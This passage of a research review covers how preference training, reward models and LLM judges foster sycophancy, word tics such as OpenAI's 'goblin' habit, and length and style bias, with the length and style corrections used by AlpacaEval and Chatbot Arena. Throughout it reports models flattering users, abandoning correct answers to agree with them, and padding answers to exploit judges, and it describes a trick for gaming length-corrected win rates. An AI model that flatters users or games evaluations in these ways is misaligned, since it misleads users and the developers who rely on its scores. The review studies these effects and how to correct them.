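All three final models abandon many correct answers and side with the user's opinion more than 90% of the time. These models are small, so their scores are weak evidence about the much larger models in leading chat products. The tests also use different standards. For example, the ELEPHANT score counts validation even when the user deserves it.

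Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Most of the sycophancy was already present after supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate example answers. Yang and colleagues also used each model's internal activity to score its training data for sycophancy. On average, the fine-tuning examples scored about as high as the preference data, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples. The four highest-scoring datasets for every model also came from fine-tuning. Sharma and colleagues had also found sycophancy in Claude 2 before its reinforcement learning began.

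This is good evidence that preferences are not the only source of sycophancy, but weaker evidence about what happened to GPT-4o. The three open models learned by DPO or a related method rather than from a reward model's scores, and their preference training was short. In their preference data, the chosen answers still scored higher for sycophancy than the rejected ones. Much of the fine-tuning data also came from larger models that had already been through preference training, so some of the effect of preferences may have entered during fine-tuning.

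A pass/fail reward doesn't reliably prevent sycophancy either. OLMo 3's largest single increase on the opinion test, 11.7 points, came in its last stage of training, which rewarded answers that a program could verify. That reward doesn't directly involve political or philosophical opinions, and the study doesn't explain the increase.

### A reward with visible weights

People can find out whether an ordinary reward model favors flattery only by testing it. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, built reward models in which this preference can be read directly. They started with Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models, a long statement of how they should behave. With Claude's help, they turned it into a rubric of 329 behaviors, such as overstating certainty or giving excessively harsh feedback, and used 89 of them in their experiments. A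 language model scores an answer on each behavior, and the reward is a weighted sum of those scores.

To estimate the weights, the researchers gave a model the whole constitution and a set of candidate answers, and asked it to pick the best answer, then the best of those remaining, until it had ranked them all. They then fitted a generalization of the Bradley–Terry model to find the weights that best predicted the rankings.

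Sycophancy received a positive weight when Gemma 3 12B produced the rankings, although the constitution explicitly discourages it. The weight was close to zero for Qwen3 14B and negative for GPT-OSS 20B. Written principles therefore don't guarantee that a model applying them will penalize flattery, though the weight was positive for only one of the three models. Gemma also scored the behaviors, and many of the 89 behaviors may overlap, so the positive weight could partly reflect scoring errors or another quality that accompanied sycophancy.

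Because the weight is visible, developers can change it without collecting new preferences. Gaebler and colleagues used the corrected reward

r′ = r − b·s·(g₁ + g₂),

where g₁ is the score for sycophancy, s is the standard deviation of the original rewards, and b sets the strength of the penalty. With b = 1, each additional point of sycophancy on a scale from 0 to 4 costs an answer one standard deviation. The score g₂ measures what they call performative independence, which means shifting a judgment away from what the user wants to hear. Without it, a model could avoid the penalty by being contrary.

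The researchers tested the correction on requests for feedback. For each poem or mathematical solution, a model wrote five pieces of feedback, one to justify each rating from 1 to 5. The researchers used the corrected reward to select one of the five, then fine-tuned the model on the selections. They then measured how much higher the model rated a text when the user claimed to like it than when the user claimed to dislike it. Stronger penalties substantially reduced this gap in all three models. They also reduced it substantially for written arguments, which were not in the training data. Some of the gap remained, in part because the scores for sycophancy were imprecise.

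A second approach, which gave similar results, fixes the sign of each weight in advance, so preferences can determine how heavily an undesirable behavior is penalized but can't cause it to be rewarded. Both approaches depend on someone thinking to include the behavior in the rubric. The study only tested selection from prepared answers, and reinforcement learning would be a harder test.

### Style or substance

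The reward-hacking survey by Wang and colleagues classes sycophancy, like verbosity and formatting, as exploitation of surface features. That fits some cases, such as a correct answer that opens by praising the question, but not an answer that endorses a false claim. Such an answer may please the user in the same way, but its content is wrong and rewording wouldn't fix it.

Gaebler and colleagues encountered this distinction when they wrote their rubric. Their first measure of sycophancy was based on praising language, which would have penalized deserved praise. They replaced it with a comparison in which the model answers the same request again without the user's opinion, and a grader judges how much the substance differs, from no change through a different rating to a different overall verdict. The grader must ignore tone, warmth and length. By this standard, an effusive answer with an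 unchanged verdict isn't sycophantic, though users of the April update would probably have called it flattery.

ELEPHANT's results suggest that these parts of sycophancy develop separately. Emotional validation and avoidance of direct guidance, which are largely matters of manner, rose sharply during supervised fine-tuning in all three open models. The base models already often accepted the user's assumptions, and this changed little afterwards in most of them.

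They may still affect each other in training. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher report in a 2026 *Nature* paper that training language models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. If so, a reward for a friendlier tone can change what a model tells its users. Checking for correctness would catch some of this on factual questions, but much of the harm OpenAI described, such as encouraging impulsive decisions, occurred in personal conversations where there was no correct answer to check against.

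## Word habits: how goblins spread through the GPT-5 models

Training can also make a model overuse particular words. In late 2025 and early 2026, OpenAI's models used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors more and more often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 29, 2026) traces the habit to a reward for one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. This habit is easier to track than flattery, because counting a word doesn't require judging whether an answer was too agreeable.

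### Finding the reward

After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking the model's verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked the company to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI does not report the starting rates, and the increases did not seem alarming at the time.

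Mentions of the creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4. A second investigation found them concentrated among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality. That personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so the average Nerdy response had about 78 times as many mentions as the average response without the personality.

This doesn't prove that training was responsible. The Nerdy system prompt included instructions to use playful language and enjoy the world's strangeness, which might lead any model to mention goblins occasionally. OpenAI therefore examined the rewards used in reinforcement learning, using its coding agent, Codex, to compare outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with other outputs for the same task. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to outputs with those words in 76.2% of the datasets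 audited.

OpenAI doesn't say how large the differences were or how many datasets it checked. The smallest number of datasets that gives 76.2% is 21, with 16 favoring the creature words. Even then, a reward with no preference would favor them in at least 16 datasets only about 1.3% of the time, if the datasets were independent. But unlike Bharadwaj and colleagues, OpenAI did not compare rewrites that differed in only one feature. Outputs with goblins were probably more playful in other ways, so the reward may have favored playfulness, as intended, and made goblins more common as a side effect.

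OpenAI also doesn't say whether the reward came from a reward model trained on preference pairs or from a language model prompted with a description of the personality. A trained reward model could have learned from its labels to give mentions of goblins higher scores, and correcting that would take different data. A prompted model might associate nerds with fantasy games without any preference data, in which case a new prompt might be enough. The audit is unpublished, so outsiders can't check this account, just as they couldn't check the one about GPT-4o.

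### Transfer to other prompts

OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but a third of the goblin mentions in ChatGPT's responses appeared without it. To find out whether the habit was spreading, the company tracked creature words during training in samples with and without the prompt. The words became more frequent by nearly the same proportion in both.

In an invented example, the share of answers mentioning goblins rises from 1% to 4% with the Nerdy prompt and from 0.01% to 0.04% without it. Both shares quadruple, although the first gains a hundred times as many percentage points. Training could produce this pattern by making the word more likely everywhere. A language model gives every possible next token a score and turns the scores into probabilities with an exponential function, so adding 1.39 to a rare word's score multiplies its probability by about four,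 whatever that probability was before. OpenAI does not propose this mechanism, but it would explain how the habit could spread to all of ChatGPT and remain much more common in Nerdy conversations.

The formula for the optimal policy predicts no such spread. It applies to each prompt separately, so a reward given only on Nerdy prompts would leave answers to other prompts the same as the reference model's. A real network uses the same weights for all prompts, so changing them for one prompt can change its answers to others. The KL penalty does little to prevent this when the word is rare. If nothing else changed, raising the word's share from 0.01% to 0.04% would add only about 0.00025 nats of KL divergence.

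The parallel increase is good evidence of transfer, but another reward in the same training run could also have favored creature words. Training the same model without the Nerdy reward would test this, but OpenAI reports no such run.

A small part of a reward can be enough to pass on a habit. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a policy trained on a judge's scores picked up a trait of that judge. The researchers also scored each answer with a second judge and split the reward into the average of the two scores and half their difference. The difference accounted for a few percent of the reward's variance, but removing it stopped the transfer in both setups they tested. Replacing the scores in each group of eight answers with ranks had no detectable effect, so the order of the answers was enough to pass on the trait. This experiment shows a trait passing from a judge to a policy,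 whereas OpenAI observed a habit spreading from one kind of prompt to others.

### How outputs became training data

OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which reinforcement learning rewards a playful style, and some of the rewarded answers mention goblins. The model then mentions goblins more often, and developers reuse some of its answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning. Training on those examples makes a model more likely to mention goblins.

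Suppose that 0.1% of a model's answers mention goblins and that reinforcement learning doubles the share to 0.2%. If developers fine-tune the next model on a representative sample of the resulting answers, it starts at about 0.2%, and another round of the same reward takes it to 0.4%. If they drop the reward after the first round, the share stops growing, but the fine-tuning data would still keep the next model near 0.2%.

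This helps explain why the habit continued after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. Retiring a personality removes a prompt from the product but doesn't change the model's weights or the data for its successor. Creature words became less common in GPT-5.4 Thinking's answers after the retirement, but GPT-5.5, which never had the personality, used them more than GPT-5.4 had. GPT-5.5's training had started before OpenAI found the cause, and its fine-tuning data contained many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". OpenAI also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

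The company doesn't say how many of those examples there were or whether GPT-5.5's reinforcement learning still used the Nerdy reward, so the contributions of the reward and the data remain unknown.

### The fixes

The habit was especially noticeable when GPT-5.5 wrote code. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s ‘goblin’ problem* quotes a user who found that the model kept calling bugs "gremlins" and "goblins". OpenAI added an instruction telling Codex not to mention these and other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant", as quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. The instruction appeared twice in the prompt, according to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*.

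| Fix | What it did |
|---|---|
| Retiring the Nerdy personality | Removed the setting in which creature words were most common |
| Removing the reward that favored creature words | Treated the original cause, for later training |
| Filtering creature words out of training data | Treated the reuse of earlier outputs, for later training |
| Adding the instruction to Codex | Discouraged the words without changing the model |

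OpenAI published a command that removes the instruction, for users who want the goblin references back. The reward and the data needed separate fixes because either could have sustained the habit on its own. Filtering by word works only for tics that someone has noticed, and it would be much harder with a sentence pattern or a common word. OpenAI's post has no figures for a model trained after both changes, so it doesn't show how well they worked.

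### "Delve" and other overused words

The best-known word habit of chat models is probably "delve". In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) try to identify such words and explain their overuse. They looked for words that had become more common in biomedical abstracts between 2020 and 2024 for no obvious reason, and that ChatGPT-3.5 used more than human authors did. They found 21, including "delves", which had risen from 0.21 to 14.38 occurrences per million words.

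The 21 words were much rarer in news text, Wikipedia and scientific abstracts than in ChatGPT's writing, which counts against the idea that the model simply copied the word frequencies in its training data. They were also not especially common in any regional variety of English. Some commentators had suggested Nigerian English as the source, because many of the people who rate answers for AI companies work in Africa.

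Juzek and Ward also asked people in India to choose between abstracts with and without these words and found no significant preference overall. When "delve" appeared in the first sentence, participants preferred the other abstract, perhaps because they already associated the word with AI. Forcing ChatGPT to include the words may also have made those abstracts worse.

A second study, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025), used a better design, comparing Llama 3.2-3B Base with the Instruct version, which has been through fine-tuning and preference training. Both models continued the first halves of 9,853 abstracts from 2020. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 uses per million words in the base model's text to 51.4 in the Instruct model's, and "underscore" from 4.3 to 124.9. The Instruct model used 814 words significantly more than the base model did, and it used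 813 of those more than the human authors had.

To see whether people prefer such words, the researchers had the Instruct model write up to 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts. They discarded versions with the most notorious words, including "delve", and scored the rest based on how much more often the Instruct model used each word. They then chose 30 pairs of versions that were similar in length but had very different scores. The model had chosen its own words, so the texts avoided the forced wording of the earlier experiment.

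The study recruited 400 participants, mostly in Africa, to resemble the people who rate answers for AI companies. In the 4,039 ratings left after exclusions, participants preferred the version with more of the overused words 52.4% of the time.

The paper calls this result highly significant, but its test treats every rating as independent, although each person rated up to 20 pairs. A second analysis allows for differences between people and between pairs, but it tests whether the preference rate differs from zero when it should test against 50%. Its reported figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so 52.4% is only about 1.5 standard errors above 50%. The experiment therefore gives weak support to the idea that raters like these words.

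A preference of that size could still matter, because with β = 0.1 the optimal policy would make the preferred abstract 2.6 times as likely as the other if both started out equally likely. That is far less than the 84-fold increase in "nuanced", and the pairs differed in several words at once. Participants also chose the version with "nuanced" only 46.6% of the time, so the experiment doesn't explain the largest increase it was meant to explain.

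### Pretraining and fine-tuning as rival explanations

The Instruct version of Llama differs from the base model in other ways besides preference training. Juzek and Ward argue that nobody has shown these other differences, including instruction tuning, to cause overuse. Later evidence makes that harder to maintain. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) reports an experiment in which 105 models were asked to "pick a word", and 46% of their answers were "serendipity". The base version of OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model with published training stages, never gave that answer in 199 attempts. Supervised fine-tuning on example answers raised the share to 14%. Preference training with DPO then reduced it to 7%, and reinforcement learning reduced it to 2%.

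Pretraining also played a part. Parikh asked models for examples of 95 everyday categories, such as trees and tools, and compared their most popular answers. Across all 96 prompts, the base models already ranked the most common answer first among about six popular candidates 56% to 68% of the time, compared with 17% by chance. Fine-tuning made the models give such answers more often, but it didn't make them rank those answers first more often. These results may not apply to "delve" or goblins, because choosing a one-word answer is a different task from writing prose.

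Both stages seem to contribute to a Chinese sentence pattern that means "not X, but Y". Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Not X, but When*, found it 2.5 to 9.2 times as often in the answers of five commercial models as in human writing. They classified 52.8% of a sample of the models' uses as correct but unnecessary, compared with 33.3% of the human uses. When they reworded the unnecessary cases as "Y, not X", three of five reward models favored the original in 68% to 77% of the comparisons that weren't ties. One of the other two favored the reworded version.

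In open models, the pattern became more frequent after supervised fine-tuning in all five families and increased again after DPO in the two that had that stage. In two public preference datasets, preferred answers were 14.7% and 26.5% more likely than rejected ones to contain it. Peng and colleagues stress that these observations don't establish which stage or data caused the increase. Ten of the twelve open models they tested also used the pattern less often than people did, so open models may reveal little about the commercial models' overuse.

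*Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) attributes the English version of the pattern partly to web advertising and motivational posts in pretraining data. It describes RLHF as the more important cause, but says this is an inference from research on single words.

Pretraining may explain why OpenAI's models used goblins and gremlins in their playful metaphors, but it can't readily explain why these metaphors became more frequent on the same prompts during reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning data is a stronger alternative explanation for GPT-5.5, but some of that data came from earlier models that the Nerdy reward had already influenced. Separating the effects of the reward and the reused outputs would require repeated training runs from the same starting model, including or removing each independently.

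## Correcting for length and style in AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena

Developers choose training methods partly by comparing the resulting models' answers. If the judge favors long answers, a model that has learned to pad its answers will look like an improvement. In the 2023 study of three RLHF tasks, a reward for length alone raised win rates about as much as a learned reward model did. The reward model and the judge often favor the same qualities, so developers can't rely on one to reveal the other's mistakes.

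AlpacaEval, with its LLM judge, and Chatbot Arena, with its human voters, have both tried to separate length and style from quality by regression.

### A win rate at equal length

AlpacaEval gives 805 fixed instructions to the evaluated model and to a baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo. A judge based on GPT-4 Turbo reads both answers and estimates the probability that the evaluated model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities. AlpacaEval's designers randomized the order of the answers but did not correct for length, because the data they analyzed showed that people also tended to prefer longer answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports that the leaderboard later proved easy to game in ways that probably would not have worked on people.

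They set out to estimate what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. To do this, they fitted a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts. For an evaluated model m, a baseline b and an instruction x, the predicted probability that m wins is

σ(θ_m − θ_b + φ·tanh(Δ/s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b)·γ_x).

Here σ is the same function as in the Bradley–Terry model, Δ is the length of m's answer minus the length of the baseline's, and s is the standard deviation of that difference.

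- The model term, θ_m − θ_b, represents the overall difference in quality between the two models.
- The length term, φ·tanh(Δ/s), represents the effect of length on the verdict. The function tanh keeps its value between −1 and 1, so extra length matters less and less as the difference grows.
- The instruction term, (ψ_m − ψ_b)·γ_x, allows for some instructions being harder for the baseline than others.

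When the two answers are equally long, Δ is zero and the length term disappears. The corrected win rate is therefore the average prediction without that term:

100 × the average over x of σ(θ_m − θ_b + (ψ_m − ψ_b)·γ_x).

The result still behaves like a win rate. A model scores 50% against itself, and swapping the two models changes a 30% win rate to 70%. Dubois and colleagues estimate the instruction difficulties once, from all the models together, and fit the other coefficients separately for each model, so adding a model to the leaderboard does not change the existing scores.

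The correction raised the win rate of gpt4_0613, a version of GPT-4 from June 2023, from 15.8% to 30.2% and moved it up 20 places. Its answers were on average 56% as long as the baseline's. Treating the 805 instructions as one gives a rough estimate of the length term. The two win rates correspond to log-odds of −1.673 and −0.838, so the length term would be −0.835, meaning that the shorter answers divided the model's odds of winning by about 2.3. If its typical answer was one standard deviation shorter than the baseline's, the tanh factor would be tanh(−1), or −0.76, and φ would be about 1.1.

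### Testing the correction

Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by telling models to answer as concisely as possible without leaving out necessary information, or to give as much detail as possible. They compared the results with those from the standard prompt.

Each cell gives the win rate before and after the correction.

| Model | Concise prompt | Standard prompt | Verbose prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
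| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% → 41.9% | 50.0% → 50.0% | 64.3% → 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% → 23.0% | 18.3% → 23.7% | 24.6% → 23.2% |
| gpt4_0613 | 9.4% → 21.6% | 15.8% → 30.2% | 23.2% → 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% → 18.2% | 15.7% → 25.3% | 24.4% → 30.3% |

Adding one sentence to the prompt let GPT-4 Turbo beat its own standard answers 64.3% of the time before the correction and 51.6% of the time after it. The correction also made Mixtral's score almost independent of the prompt. But gpt4_0613 and Claude 2.1 still lost more than a quarter of their corrected win rates when prompted to be concise. Their concise answers may have left out something useful, or the regression may have removed only part of the judge's length bias.

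The correction also changed the ranking. Proprietary models, which often wrote shorter answers, generally gained. Claude 3 Opus rose from 29.0% to 40.4%. One open model, Snorkel-Mistral-PairRM-DPO-best-of-16, whose answers were 28% longer than the baseline's, fell from 34.9% to 30.0% and lost eight places. Open models that had been through RLHF fell furthest in the ranking, and Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with those models having exploited the judge's length bias. A developer who kept whichever version scored best on AlpacaEval would have tended to select for length, even without intending to.

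Dubois and colleagues also compared AlpacaEval's ranking with Chatbot Arena's. Across 38 models, the rank correlation was 0.94 before the correction and 0.98 after it. They call this a significant increase, but its bootstrap p-value is 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The comparison can't show that the corrected scores are free of length bias, because Arena's voters favor long answers too. Closer agreement with them suggests that the judge had favored length more than the voters did.

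This kind of correction creates a new way to cheat. Someone could leave a model's best answers alone and cut the others to a few characters. The model would then lose mainly when its answers were short, and the regression would attribute the losses to length. When the researchers did this to GPT-4's answers, an ordinary win rate of 3.7% became a corrected one of 25.9%. They therefore added a penalty on large values of φ, which reduced the corrected figure to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected rate. An alternative method, which averages the results for longer and shorter answers separately, was much easier to exploit, and the same trick raised its win rate by 40.8 points.

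### What else sways an LLM judge

Things other than length can also sway an LLM judge. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) studied judges on Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark in which a judge compares each model's answers to 500 questions with those of an early GPT-4. They asked the judge for an overall preference and one on each of five criteria. The table gives each criterion's average correlation with the overall score, for four judges from OpenAI and Anthropic.

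| Criterion | Correlation with overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

The same judge gave both kinds of rating, so the style score may partly reflect the overall verdict. A correlation of 0.999 is therefore weak evidence that style determined the verdict.

Feuer and colleagues provide better evidence because they altered the answers directly. They took answers from the highest-scoring model they had tested, an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, and introduced one kind of fault at a time. Changing one important fact in each answer reduced the model's score by 13%, and making the answers repetitive and bland reduced it by 8%. Compressing the answers as much as possible reduced it by 63%, and rewriting them in an obnoxious, sarcastic tone reduced it by 96%.

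Readers might also dislike sarcasm more than a single error, and heavy compression can make an answer hard to follow. The study has no human ratings of the altered answers, and the judge in this test was GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Even so, compressing the answers lowered their scores almost five times as much as adding an important error to each. Training or selecting a policy with such a judge would reward expansiveness much more than factual accuracy. Feuer and colleagues call the result "stylistic reward hacking", and use it to explain how an eight-billion-parameter model that gave long, bland and polite answers could outrank GPT-4.

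They also compared how different benchmarks ranked eight leading models. Arena-Hard-Auto's rankings had a correlation of 0.81 with Chatbot Arena, but only 0.40 with HELM and 0.51 with LiveBench, two benchmarks that check answers against known solutions. Rankings from human votes had somewhat higher correlations with HELM (0.68) and LiveBench (0.65). With eight models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.71 to differ significantly from zero, so the strength of the relationships with HELM and LiveBench remains uncertain.

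LLM judges may also favor their own writing. Dubois and colleagues found that Mistral Large gave its own answers a win rate of 45.5% against GPT-4 Turbo's, while the usual judge gave them 32.7% and Claude 3 Opus gave them 28.2%. But all three judges ranked the five models tested in the same order. In *Self-Preference of AI Judges* (September 2026), Arena, the company that now runs Chatbot Arena, reports that LLM judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than people do. Such figures depend heavily on how self-preference is measured. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026), Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues identify a flaw in earlier experiments and estimate that correcting it could reduce measurement error by 89.6%.

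### Style control in Chatbot Arena

Human votes aren't biased by an LLM judge's preference for its own writing, but length still affects them. Chatbot Arena's users write their own prompts and don't know which models they are comparing. The site fits a Bradley–Terry model to their votes, which gives each model a strength β such that A beats B with probability σ(β_A − β_B).

In 2024, LMSYS, the group that then ran the site, introduced a version that adjusts for style. As LMSYS's *Does style matter?* explains, the regression gets four extra features, so that the probability becomes

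σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁Z₁ + γ₂Z₂ + γ₃Z₃ + γ₄Z₄).

The features Z compare the two answers' length in tokens and their numbers of Markdown headers, lists and bold passages. LMSYS computes each feature as (a − b)/(a + b), where a and b are the values for the two answers, and then normalizes it. Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by 0.02 on this scale, while answers of 40 and 20 differ by 0.33. The coefficients γ measure how much each feature helps an answer win, and the ranking uses only the β values.

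| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and Markdown | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Markdown only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length had by far the largest effect. If the normalization gives each feature a standard deviation of 1, an answer that is one standard deviation longer beats an otherwise equal one 56% of the time. An answer with one standard deviation more lists wins only 50.8% of the time. Without length in the regression, the coefficient for lists is more than three times as large, so most of the apparent appeal of lists came from longer answers having more of them. Formatting mattered less here than the matched-pair tests of preference models would suggest.

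The ranking changed considerably. The table includes LMSYS's separate ranking for hard prompts.

| Model | Overall rank, before → after | Rank on hard prompts, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-2-mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | 16 → 11 | 11 → 7 |

These changes helped answer the user questions that had prompted the work, namely why GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, ranked so high and why Claude ranked lower than users' own experience suggested. The post also says that Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially, but its tables show the model in sixth place overall both before and after the correction, and up one place on hard prompts.

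A feature with a small coefficient can still matter for some models. Correcting for length alone moved Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 14th overall, while correcting for Markdown alone moved it to 8th. This may be partly because the model used unusually little formatting. But when the regression leaves out length, the Markdown coefficients also include some of the effect of length, so 8th place probably overstates how much plain text hurt the model's ranking.

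### Tone and emojis

In April 2025, Chen, Chiang and colleagues extended the method to emojis and tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, having noticed that recent models on the site seemed more emotionally expressive. They used Gemini 2.0 Flash to classify the tone of each model's answers, ignoring the tone of the subject, on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive.

| Feature | Coefficient |
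|---|---|
| Length | 0.2381 |
| Headers | 0.0290 |
| Lists | 0.0201 |
| Bold | 0.0135 |
| Number of emojis | −0.0039 |
| Very positive tone | 0.0285 |
| Positive tone | 0.0146 |
| Neutral tone | −0.0258 |
| Negative tone | −0.0428 |
| Very negative tone | −0.0034 |

Length again mattered most. Emojis had almost no effect of their own, consistent with the earlier finding that GPT-4 favored them but people did not. Friendly answers had an advantage over neutral ones, and this advantage grew when the researchers removed length and formatting from the regression, which suggests that friendly answers also tended to be longer or more heavily formatted.

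The raw results suggest a larger effect of tone, with very positive answers beating neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. These percentages don't adjust for which models wrote the answers, so they overstate the effect if newer and stronger models also write more cheerfully. Very negative answers beat merely negative ones 65% of the time. Chen, Chiang and colleagues think this reflects requests such as "Roast me", where users reward a model for playing along.

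With all these features in the regression, Grok-3 and the experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.7 rose.

### The experimental Llama 4 Maverick

Users had already questioned how that version of Maverick, which Meta had entered on the leaderboard as Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, related to the Maverick model that Meta had released publicly. In a statement quoted on the software developer Simon Willison's blog (2025), Arena described the entry as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said that Meta should have made this clearer.

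Arena said that Meta's interpretation of its policy did not match what it expected from companies that submit models, but it did not accuse Meta of manipulating votes. The model's name identified it as experimental but did not indicate what Meta had customized it to do. Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's contests for others to examine, promised to add the public version to the leaderboard, and changed its policies.

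For anyone choosing a model, the main problem was that the score belonged to a different model from the one they could download, and style control can't fix that. The experimental version fell when style and sentiment were controlled for, which suggests that its manner had won it some votes, but we can't tell from a regression on votes how Meta trained it or how much of its appeal was substance.

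Companies can also optimize for votes without training on them. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) criticizes companies' undisclosed private testing on Chatbot Arena and selective publication of the scores. According to The Decoder, the study used more than two million comparisons and argued that the system favored large providers, which Arena disputes. Testing many private versions and publishing the best one amounts to best-of-N sampling with voters in place of a reward model. Even if ten versions were equally good, the highest score would be about 1.5 standard errors too high on average, by chance alone. If the versions differed in style, selection would also favor whichever style voters liked.

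Arena has since tightened its rules. LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (2025), published under the company's previous name, limits the leaderboard to generally available models. Since September 2025, Arena has also marked a model's score as preliminary if the votes come from anonymous testing before the model's release. The label stays until enough new votes arrive.

### Where the counterfactual fails

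Both corrections use existing answers to estimate the results of comparisons that never took place. LMSYS acknowledges that its analysis is observational and gives the example of a reasoning question, where writing out the steps can make an answer both longer and better. The correction then removes some of that improvement from the model's score. If voters like flattery and the correction doesn't account for it, the effect of flattery still counts as part of the model's strength.

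The corrected win rate also depends on the length of the baseline's answers. For gpt4_0613, it is a prediction of how the judge would rate answers about 80% longer than the model's own. Those longer answers might contain more useful detail or only padding, but the prediction is based on the assumption that their quality would be the same. The prompt test doesn't settle whether it would be. When told to give as much detail as possible, gpt4_0613 won only 23.2% of the comparisons, below the predicted 30.2%. But the correction raised this win rate too, from 23.2% to 33.8%, which suggests that even these answers were mostly shorter than the baseline's.

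A more basic problem is that the length effect is hard to estimate for a model that never writes short answers. AlpacaEval estimates φ separately for each model by comparing its results with longer and shorter answers. Suppose all of a model's answers are so much longer than the baseline's that tanh(Δ/s) is always close to 1. If the model wins 60% of the time, the regression could set the model term to 0.4 and φ to 0, or the model term to −0.4 and φ to 0.8. Both fit the verdicts equally well, but the corrected win rate is 60% with the first and 40% with the second. The penalty on large values of φ, added to prevent cheating, pushes the estimate toward 60%, so a model that is always verbose may keep most of the benefit of its verbosity.

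Such a model is less of a problem for Chatbot Arena because it uses one length coefficient for all models and can estimate it from the others. This assumes that extra length has the same value whichever model writes it, so a model that uses 200 extra tokens for a worked example gets the same deduction as one that uses them to repeat itself.

Controlled experiments would avoid some of these problems. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomized trials on the effects of length and Markdown. Another approach is to compare policies trained to produce answers of similar length.

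### How the leaderboards treat style now

Researchers who use AlpacaEval now commonly report the length-controlled win rate, as several of the reward-model studies do. The win rate's formula has no term for formatting or tone, although Dubois and colleagues note that others could add them in the same way.

Arena seems to have made style control the default for ordinary chat by August 2025. According to an entry from that month in Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the ranking for web search would default to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model because style had different effects there. Arena still maintained a style-controlled table for text in 2026, when staff updated it after the user andreferretti complained in *Text style control is out of sync*. In May 2026, Arena used the same regression technique to correct two biases in votes collected during ordinary conversations. Voters had favored the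 answer on the left and had favored models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies.

In July 2026, Arena added an optional ranking that combines votes with factual accuracy, which gets a weight of 25% by default. *Factuality in the Arena* argues that good style is part of communicating well and that the deeper worry is style that hides errors. Arena therefore extracts claims from a sample of answers, checks them with search agents, and compares the average probability that each answer's claims are true. Accuracy had only a weak positive correlation with human preference, and most of the models that voters liked best lost points as the weight on accuracy rose.

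This catches confident errors that style control would miss, but averaging over claims can favor padding. An answer with one false claim among five would average 80% if the checks were perfect. Adding five true but trivial claims would raise the average to 90%, and voters might also prefer the longer answer.

Arena also uses a reward model in AutoEval, a system introduced later the same month that gives new models a provisional score before enough people have voted on them. Arena trained the reward model on millions of votes and uses its predictions in place of new votes. For models released after April 2026, the resulting ranking correlated above 0.98 with the ranking from live votes. A reward model that predicts votes this well has probably learned the voters' preference for length. AutoEval uses Arena's usual ranking method, so style control could remove some of that preference from the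 ranking, but the reward model's scores would still reflect it. The post does not discuss length or formatting.

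## Length penalties and capped scores

AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena correct for length after training. A developer can also intervene during training, by leaving the reward model unchanged and adjusting the reward calculated from its scores. One way is to reduce the reward as answers get longer. Another is to limit how much the reward can rise once a score is high enough.

### Charging for each token

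The plainest penalty replaces the score r with

r − α·length,

where α is the price of a token. In the earlier calculation, the score rose by 0.002 per token and training lengthened the average answer from 200 tokens to 250. A price of 0.002 would hold the average at 200, and a price of 0.003 would lower it to 175. The price therefore has to match the slope of the score, which differs between prompts and changes as the policy changes. *ODIN* makes a similar point, that removing the correlation would mean tracking how reward and length vary together throughout training. Its researchers settled for a constant α that they tuned by hand. The penalty improved judged quality at a given length, though less than their own reward model, which has a separate output for length.

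Singhal and colleagues tied the price to the spread of the rewards. Their reward was

r + (1 − len/N)·σ,

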